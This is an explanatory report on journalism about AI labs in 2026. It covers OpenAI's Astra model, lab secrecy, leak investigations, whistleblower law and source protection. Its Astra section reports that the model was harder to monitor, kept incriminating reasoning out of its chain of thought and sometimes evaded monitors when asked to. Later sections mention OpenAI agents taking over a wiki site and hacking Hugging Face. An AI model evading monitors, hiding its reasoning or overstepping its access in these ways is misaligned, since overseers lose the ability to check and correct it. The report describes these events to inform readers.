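On 1 September 2026 The Information published an exclusive about OpenAI's next model. Its podcast page lists the story as *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). According to Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores*, the story relied on one source familiar with the model's development. The source said OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, which could improve the model's performance but make its reasoning harder to supervise.

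A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps as text, called its chain of thought, which people or other programs can check for signs of misbehaviour. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs data through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text, and the extra passes leave no text to check. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with published weights that passes its data through the same 22 blocks of layers twice, which gives it the processing depth of 44 blocks while storing only 22.

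Pachocki replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). He added that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This limits how much hidden processing Astra does, but Pachocki did not say that Astra has no loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that The Information's article had already mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

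Accounts differ on whether OpenAI has confirmed the technique. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would mean it used some. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that Pachocki's published sentence does not confirm it, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that sentence.

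Within two days, OpenAI confirmed the source's more worrying point, that Astra is harder to supervise. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Britain's AI Security Institute also found Astra more opaque than earlier models, according to The Stack.

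None of this shows that looping was the cause. In his 6 September essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and he gave other reasons, including that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Looping could plausibly add to what models can do without writing it down, but Pachocki attributes that ability to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

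The evidence therefore favours the source's claim about the technique and supports the claim about the loss of visibility, but it doesn't settle whether the two are linked. Pachocki had every reason to deny the technique outright if the report was wrong, and The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI later opened a leak inquiry. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* was describing the change in design as a fact, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence but goes further than OpenAI's published statements.

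### Altman's dismissal in court

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a rare chance to compare anonymously sourced reporting with sworn testimony. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published one of the most detailed press accounts of Sam Altman's dismissal. Keach Hagey, who wrote it, also wrote a book about Altman and drew on more than 250 interviews with named and unnamed people. In October 2025, lawyers asked Ilya Sutskever, a member of the board that dismissed Altman, about parts of the article. He testified that he had not spoken to Hagey.

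| Press account | Testimony | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executives collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, with screenshots. | Sutskever sent directors a 52-page memo and said most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. | Confirmed that the material existed |
| Sutskever had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's replacement. | He agreed, and said he had considered it for at least a year. | Confirmed |
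| Sutskever expected employees to cheer the dismissal. | He expected them not to "feel strongly either way". | Corrected |
| Altman misrepresented a company lawyer's view on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. | Sutskever relied on Murati, never asked the lawyer, and did not know whether the review took place. | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's board and Anthropic discussed a merger. | Sutskever joined a call about it with Anthropic's leaders but did not know which side made the first approach. | Talks confirmed; who began them unresolved |
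| A letter about Q* contributed to the dismissal. | Toner described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. | Unresolved |

The press accounts are most reliable on events and documents. The one clear correction concerns what Sutskever was thinking. Several people could have known about his memo or joined the merger call, but only he knew what he expected employees to do. Since he had not spoken to Hagey, that detail must have come from somebody else.

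Retelling can also introduce errors. According to AIWI's summary of the Journal article, Altman told the board that OpenAI's lawyers had approved GPT-4 Turbo. In a heading in his memo, apparently about the same episode, Sutskever accuses Altman of lying to Murati, who was not on the board.

Testimony can also look more independent than it is. Murati's trial testimony about Altman's honesty, which Bloomberg Government reported, agrees with Sutskever's memo, but much of the memo came from her, so the two are not fully separate sources.

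Sworn witnesses may also have their own interests. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees. The lawyers also chose which sentences to ask about, so the table cannot be used to estimate an error rate for Hagey's article or for anonymous sourcing in general.

### The water figure in "Empire of AI"

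Official documents can mislead a reporter too. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI and the AI industry, that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao (2025) explained in a correction that the real ratio was about one to one.

Hao had taken the residents' water use from a Chilean government document that labelled its figures as litres when they were in cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the document understated the residents' use a thousandfold. It was possible to catch the mistake without knowing anything about data centres, because the figure, read as litres, gave each of the district's roughly 88,000 residents about 58 litres a year, less than a glass of water a day. Hao accepted that such a check would have prevented the error.

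A reader, Andy Masley, caught the error. WIRED (2025) describes him as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington who had spent months challenging claims about AI's water use. Whatever his motives, anyone could check the arithmetic, which would have been impossible if the figure had come from an unnamed official.

Hao's corrected calculation compares the 5.33 billion litres a year that Google asked to draw at most for the data centre with the 5.10 billion that residents used in 2019, a ratio of 1.045. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao rejected a lower estimate because experts do not agree on how much to subtract and companies can later ask for more. She now writes that the centre "could use" more water than the population, which is defensible as a statement about the maximum. Masley writes that the centre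 is "actually using" about a fifth as much, although it was only a proposal and was not yet running.

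## What AI labs keep secret and how they enforce it

Frontier labs bind their staff with confidentiality agreements, so an engineer who tells a reporter that her lab cut a safety test short has probably broken hers. OpenAI has repeatedly looked for the people behind leaks. Labs have good reasons for some of their secrecy, depending on what it protects.

### Four kinds of secrecy

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. At an AI lab, this might be a method that makes training cheaper. A rival who learned the method would save the cost of discovering it, and companies would have less reason to pay for research if competitors could take the results.

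Labs keep some information secret to guard against theft, sabotage and espionage. This includes passwords, network layouts and, above all, a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Weights are usually trade secrets too, but their theft can hurt people other than the owner, because a thief can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

Reputational secrecy protects a company from criticism. If a lab breaks a promise about testing, a rival can't use that fact to build a better model, but customers, investors or regulators might think less of the lab.

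Governments keep secrets about AI testing too. An agency that checks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has good reason to withhold the questions and answers. But official secrecy can also hide ordinary failures. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* cautions that the public might not be able to see those reports.

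Many secrets fall into more than one category. A model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged and how data moves through them, is normally a trade secret, but it can also affect public safety. If OpenAI's Astra runs data through the same layers repeatedly, as The Information reported, rivals have learned something about how OpenAI improved the model, and the public now knows one possible reason why its reasoning is harder to supervise.

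A failed safety test can also involve both security and reputational secrets. Suppose a lab finds that its chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if a user phrases the request in a certain way. The phrasing is a security secret, at least until the lab fixes the fault. The lab's decision to release the model anyway is a reputational secret. The lab could argue that news of the failure alone would send people looking for the phrasing, but that justifies only a delay in disclosing it.

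Labs have the weakest case for secrecy when they keep a shortened testing schedule private. Before a release, rivals might use the schedule to work out when the model is coming, which is commercially useful for a few weeks. After the release, secrecy protects little except the lab's reputation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI used its exit paperwork to stop former employees from criticising it. The company paid staff partly in units, a form of equity that employees earn, or "vest", over time. One person who resigned that year had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep units that had already vested (OpenAI, 2024).

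A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. In this one, the employee also promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no time limit and no exception for true statements. The employee could disclose the terms only to immediate family, a lawyer, a tax adviser and an accountant. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. The employee could still give information to government agencies, but not to the press.

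The confidentiality clause covered far more than trade secrets. OpenAI's examples of proprietary information included "policies", "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies", so an engineer could hardly describe a shortened safety test without disclosing something the clause covered.

Employees had little time to get advice. The covering letter gave them 60 days, but the release itself became void unless they signed it within seven days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

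Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the clause and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

On 22 May Piper published a second story, based on OpenAI's own documents, which made it harder to believe that Altman hadn't known about the arrangement. The exit papers carry the names of Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handled employees' equity, and Piper reported that these gave the company sweeping powers over that equity. Altman may have signed without reading every clause or knowing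 how his staff used those powers, but senior people had put their names to the arrangement.

Piper also reported that when one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI was private, so its equity had no open market, and equity he could never sell would have been worth little to him.

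On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI backed down in a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles reported on. The company promised not to cancel vested units or enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

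It remained unclear how many former employees were still bound, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported only that "a majority" had been released. It was also unclear whether OpenAI's message was legally binding. The original release agreement could be amended only in a document that both sides signed, and the message was one-sided, although a court might well have held OpenAI to its word. OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity also did not guarantee that a critic would be allowed to sell it.

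People still disagree about what Altman knew. In a court declaration in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew and how involved he was, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

OpenAI's retreat left former employees freer to give their opinions, but their continuing duty of confidentiality still limited the evidence they could give. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first, a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The old agreement was designed to prevent such remarks. Even without it, he could still have breached his contract if he had supported the remark with an internal document. That month he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI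 and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

### How OpenAI looks for leakers

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking. Futurism, summarising the report, said it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. If his account is right, the case did not involve the press.

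The dismissals came a few months after OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator", whose duties included "analyzing anomalous activities". By 2026 it apparently had a version of ChatGPT that did part of this job. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises The Information's account of how the tool works. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can search the company's documents and employees' email and Slack messages. It then identifies files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

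Such a tool would be most useful for tracing the source of a detailed story. Suppose an article contains three facts, each from a different file. If 200 people could open the first file, 60 the second and 25 the third, perhaps only four could open all three, so investigators would have four people to question instead of 200. But if the source heard the facts in meetings and never opened the files, all four may be innocent.

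It is not clear whether the tool has ever identified anyone, and it has not stopped leaks. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal Slack messages to describe an argument inside the company. It was published on 2 October 2026, just after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three more researchers over their handling of confidential information. The tool could still deter people without catching them. An employee who knows her employer can search her messages may decide not to contact a reporter, and nobody outside the company would notice that a story was missing.

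### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI has also used subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence, to seek its critics' correspondence. It served them on at least seven non-profits in 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk. One was Encode, an AI policy group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and helped draft SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had also questioned the restructuring, received a demand for all its communications with journalists.

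Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether competitors were behind the groups. He said that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and called the subpoena intimidation. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money if OpenAI had simply asked.

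Kwon's explanation fits the questions about funding much better than the demand for messages to journalists. If Musk had been secretly directing a campaign, those messages might conceivably have shown it. But obtaining all of them could also have shown OpenAI which of its former employees were helping reporters. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas and said he was possibly risking his career by doing so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

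Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI never replied. Even if the sender does not pursue a subpoena, a small organisation may have to pay a lawyer to object to it. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

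### The case for secrecy

Anything a lab tells the public also reaches its rivals and foreign intelligence services. This is the best reason for strict secrecy, and the threat is real. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. When prosecutors first charged him, they alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*.

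In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, another employee found the device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged in behind a television. Investigators say Alfozan entered the room on 5 October to retrieve it, and that one of his bags contained another similar recorder.

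A court filing alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, according to a Reuters investigation republished by NDTV. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not espionage, and the charge remains unproven. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

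Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company had kept too little secret from its own staff. Anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. In 2023 an outsider hacked OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Aschenbrenner then sent some directors his memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In July 2026 security researchers used a model from Anthropic to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached its main store of code. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls.

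Defenders of leak investigations can add that a company does not know at first whether someone copying files is a journalist's source or a spy, because both may leave the same traces. If a lab promised to ignore anyone who said they were talking to the press, spies would make the same claim.

These are good arguments for locking down files, checking who opens them and punishing theft, but much weaker ones for OpenAI's exit agreements. A promise not to disparage the company would not have stopped anyone from planting a recorder, and criticism based on public facts gives a foreign government no new information.

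Strict secrecy can make security worse. According to Reuters, OpenAI staff had complained internally about weak controls for years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Some of those complaints became public because insiders talked. Their accounts may have helped attackers a little, but after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a new "internal security sprint". The timing suggests that the request may have prompted the sprint, though OpenAI had already begun moving engineers to security work in August.

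### Separating legitimate secrets from public-interest information

Critics of the labs object that the rules protecting weights and training methods also let a company hide its failures. They do not usually want the weights or methods themselves published. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, gives the example of OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. Koch (2026), who runs AIWI, argues more generally in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that it is dangerous to leave labs to oversee themselves.

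Labs can often disclose a failure without the details that a competitor or criminal could use. The public can learn that a lab stopped a test after two days without seeing the test questions. This can work even for a model's architecture. OpenAI kept Astra's design secret but admitted that the model was harder to monitor, so outsiders could judge the risk to some extent, though not whether rivals who copied the design would have the same problem.

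The harder problem is who should decide what to remove, since a company has an obvious reason to remove too much. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about its agents' hack of Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Some of those details may have been dangerous to publish, but outsiders cannot check that without seeing them.

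An employee with a grievance may make the opposite mistake, not realising that a detail she considers harmless would save a rival months of work or give someone the last piece of information they need. A reporter usually knows even less about what rivals would find useful. It therefore makes sense for someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the company to look at the full record first. This could be a regulator or an outside evaluator, provided they are allowed to publish what they find.

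### What employees may disclose, and to whom

American law mostly protects employees who take their concerns to the government rather than to the press. Of the main laws and proposals that could apply to AI labs, only the European one clearly protects some disclosures to reporters.

| Law | Status | Whom an employee may tell | Talking to a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Government and law enforcement agencies; managers and colleagues who can investigate | Not protected |
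| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state Attorney General; federal authorities; managers and certain colleagues who can investigate | Not explicitly protected |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | In force | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal | Not protected |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress; managers and colleagues who can investigate | Not protected |
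| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force through national laws | Employers and public authorities; the public in some cases | Protected under conditions |

Section 1102.5 protects all employees in California, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Many AI risks don't involve breaking the law, so SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. According to the text published by FindLaw, SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent such reports.

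The law's added whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit partly to late amendments. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. Contractors, who do much of labs' safety testing, have no protection under the law.

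SB 53's protection for the engineer with the shortened test would depend on what her lab had promised. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If her lab had promised a longer test in its framework, she could report the breach to the Attorney General whatever her job was. If it had made no such promise, she would need to hold one of the covered jobs and have reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. SB 53 would not clearly protect her in either case if she told a newspaper.

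If a lab dismissed an employee for making a report, it would probably give another reason. California's SB 53 makes this defence harder. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab, so her right to sue for damages is the larger deterrent.

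Some employees have shared information with outside AI safety organisations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks the law should probably not protect employees who do this. His view has some merit, because a private group may have no duty to keep the information safe. Reporting to the government avoids that problem, but the official who receives the report may do nothing. According to LawAI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law.

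Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current staff, former employees and contractors, and would stop companies from enforcing non-disclosure agreements against protected reports. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, though their request isn't binding.

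The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 had already addressed part of that concern. It protects employees from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A company could still sue an employee who gave the same document to a reporter.

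Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to protect some public disclosures too. They say that letting employees go directly to the public is unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private employees but overstated for federal ones. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 can protect a federal employee who speaks to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. A government employee who tests AI models may therefore have more legal protection for talking to reporters than the engineers who build them.

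The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, goes further for private-sector employees. It protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities and getting no appropriate action, normally within three months. They are also protected if they go public straight away because they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the breach or might expose them to retaliation. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it reveals a trade secret. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, now including the AI Act, and mainly helps people who work in Europe. An engineer in a lab's Dublin office might therefore be able to lawfully give a newspaper a document that her colleague in San Francisco could not.

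## How encryption and law protect sources

An engineer in San Francisco who gives a newspaper an internal document has little legal protection against her employer, so her job depends on the employer not identifying her. Encrypted messaging protects her conversation with the reporter, but it hides her less than many people expect because leak investigators often look elsewhere.

### How end-to-end encryption works

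Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a very large secret number, can make it readable again. An ordinary email provider usually holds the keys to the messages on its servers, so it can read them and hand them to a court. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. Signal, the app many reporters advertise to sources, works roughly like this:

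1. When the engineer installs the app, her phone creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays on the phone. The public key goes to Signal's server, which gives it to anyone who wants to write to her. The reporter's phone does the same.
2. To write to the reporter, the engineer's phone combines her private key with his public key to compute a secret. His phone can compute the same secret from his private key and her public key.
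3. Her phone uses the secret to lock the message and sends the scrambled text to the server.
4. The server passes the text to the reporter's phone, which unlocks it.

Two phones can agree on a secret even if the server sees everything they exchange, as an example with small numbers shows. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The engineer's phone picks 7 as its private key, raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is 17. The reporter's phone picks 3 and publishes the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The engineer's phone then raises 10 to the power of 7, the reporter's phone raises 17 to the power of 3, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 14. Someone with access to the server could see 17 and 10 but would need one of the private keys to get 14. Anyone could find keys this small by trial and error, but Signal's keys are too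 large for any existing computer to find that way.

Signal also changes the key with every message and deletes the old ones, so someone who steals a phone cannot use it to decrypt messages they intercepted months earlier. Whoever controls the server could still give the engineer their own public key in place of the reporter's. The engineer and the reporter can rule this out by comparing the "safety number" that the app shows on both phones.

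### What can expose a source

Investigators can identify a source from the content of messages, from metadata, from a device or from the published story. End-to-end encryption reliably protects only message content, and only while it is travelling between devices.

Metadata is the record of who communicated with whom, when and how often. If an engineer phones a reporter the night before a story appears, her phone company has a record of the call, and an investigator may not need to know what she said. The messaging app Signal keeps very little of this information. When a federal grand jury demanded its records on a user in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the person had joined and last connected. Even if the engineer and the reporter use Signal, their phones still list each other as contacts.

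A device can expose everything its owner can see. Anyone holding the engineer's unlocked phone can open Signal and read whatever messages are there, because the app has already decrypted them. If she uses Signal on a work laptop, her employer's monitoring software may be able to record the screen.

A published story can expose its source, because a company can compare the details with records of who had access to them. Sources have less control over this risk than over any other. In 2017 a reporter showed the US government a copy of a classified document that Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, had sent to The Intercept. The government found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from her work computer. She had sent the document by post, so encrypting it would not have protected her.

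Some newsrooms also run SecureDrop, a system for receiving documents, maintained by the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation. The source uploads files to a web page through Tor, a network that hides the source's internet address. SecureDrop encrypts the files for the newsroom and gives the source a random passphrase for collecting replies. Journalists then carry the encrypted files to a computer that never goes online and open them there.

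| Exposure | Signal | Disappearing messages | SecureDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Hides messages from phone companies and from Signal itself | Limit how long a readable copy exists | Encrypts files so that only the newsroom can open them |
| Metadata | Signal's servers keep very little | Leave the contact and the chat in place | Tor hides the source's address, even from the newsroom |
| Device | Little protection once someone unlocks it | Remove old messages, but the timer setting stays visible | Newsroom opens files offline; the source's own computer may keep traces |
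| Published story | None | None | None |

SecureDrop protects a source's identity best, but claims from a source who never gives a name are harder to check. Signal's disappearing messages are deleted from both phones after a chosen time, but the recipient can photograph the screen first, and anyone who opens the chat can see that the timer is on.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. Security officers saw on the phones that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous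 meetings about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The alleged contact was with a researcher, not a reporter, but OpenAI apparently suspected that an employee had told Greenblatt confidential information and that he had passed it to The Information. OpenAI opened the inquiry within weeks of the publication's story about the design of its Astra model, and Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information confidential information and says he never shares such information with reporters. The three researchers deny sharing any with anyone outside OpenAI.

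Korbak and Balesni also say that OpenAI knew they were talking to Greenblatt. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let the evaluation organisation METR investigate, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that work, says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack as well as on Signal. Balesni had drafted a proposal that labs should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he removed company secrets from it and sent it to Greenblatt only after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

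OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. They also said the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

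The researchers say nobody has told them what they leaked. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only a spoken explanation, about how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He and Balesni also say that managers cited the disappearing messages. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

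Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may know of serious misconduct and be keeping it private, as employers usually do, but outsiders cannot give much weight to a breach that the company won't describe. The researchers have an interest in saying that OpenAI punished them for their views. In comments quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him wished the explanation had been just a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

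The Information's story prompted the inquiry. Whatever the truth about the leak, nobody had to break Signal's encryption, because the unlocked phones showed the contact and the timer. The timer had also deleted any messages that might have cleared the researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations, including the auditors OpenAI says it wants to work with.

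### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

The government can seize a reporter's devices. Just after 6 a.m. on 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers the federal workforce. They took a phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. It was the first time the Justice Department had searched a journalist's home in a national-security leak investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026).

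The agents wanted evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor with top-secret clearance whom the FBI had arrested six days earlier. Investigators had found five times when he opened classified information that later appeared in articles Natanson wrote or co-wrote, so the published stories had helped expose him before agents had her devices.

William Porter, the magistrate judge who approved the search of Natanson's home, rejected the first versions of the warrant because he thought the government was trying to collect information about the reporter's other sources. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) gives his reasons for approving a narrower one. The government alleged that Perez-Lugones had given Natanson classified information, that the two had used Signal, and that they had set their messages to delete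 after one day. That setting, which was meant to protect a source, helped the government justify the search.

Some of Natanson's devices were harder to get into than others. Her iPhone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional Apple setting that switches off some features to make a device harder to attack. The FBI's forensic team could not extract its data, according to the court record quoted in *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (Schneier, 2026). That was a few weeks after the search, and the FBI might have found another way in later. Agents did get into her work laptop by telling her to put her finger on its fingerprint reader, according to *FBI stymied by Apple's Lockdown Mode after seizing journalist's iPhone* (Brodkin, 2026). They photographed some Signal messages visible on the laptop because the messages would soon delete themselves, according to TechStory. They had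 not got into her personal laptop, which was switched off and protected by a password.

The search therefore gave the government access to a device and, through it, some message content. It could have exposed far more, since Natanson had about 1,200 confidential sources at more than 120 federal agencies. The government acknowledged that it had grounds to obtain only a small fraction of what it had taken.

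On 21 January Porter ordered the government not to look at the material until he had decided what to do with it. On 24 February he refused to return everything, because the devices might hold top-secret information, but he ordered the return of all data outside the warrant. He wrote that letting a government team search the devices would leave "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", so he decided that the court would search them itself.

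The government objected, and on 4 May a more senior judge, Anthony Trenga, upheld the decision. The second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia suggests that there might be only a handful of relevant documents among more than a thousand irrelevant ones. By then the court could not undo some of the damage. Natanson had said in a sworn declaration that her sources went silent after the seizure and that she could no longer gather information or publish stories.

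### Demands for reporters' phone and LinkedIn records

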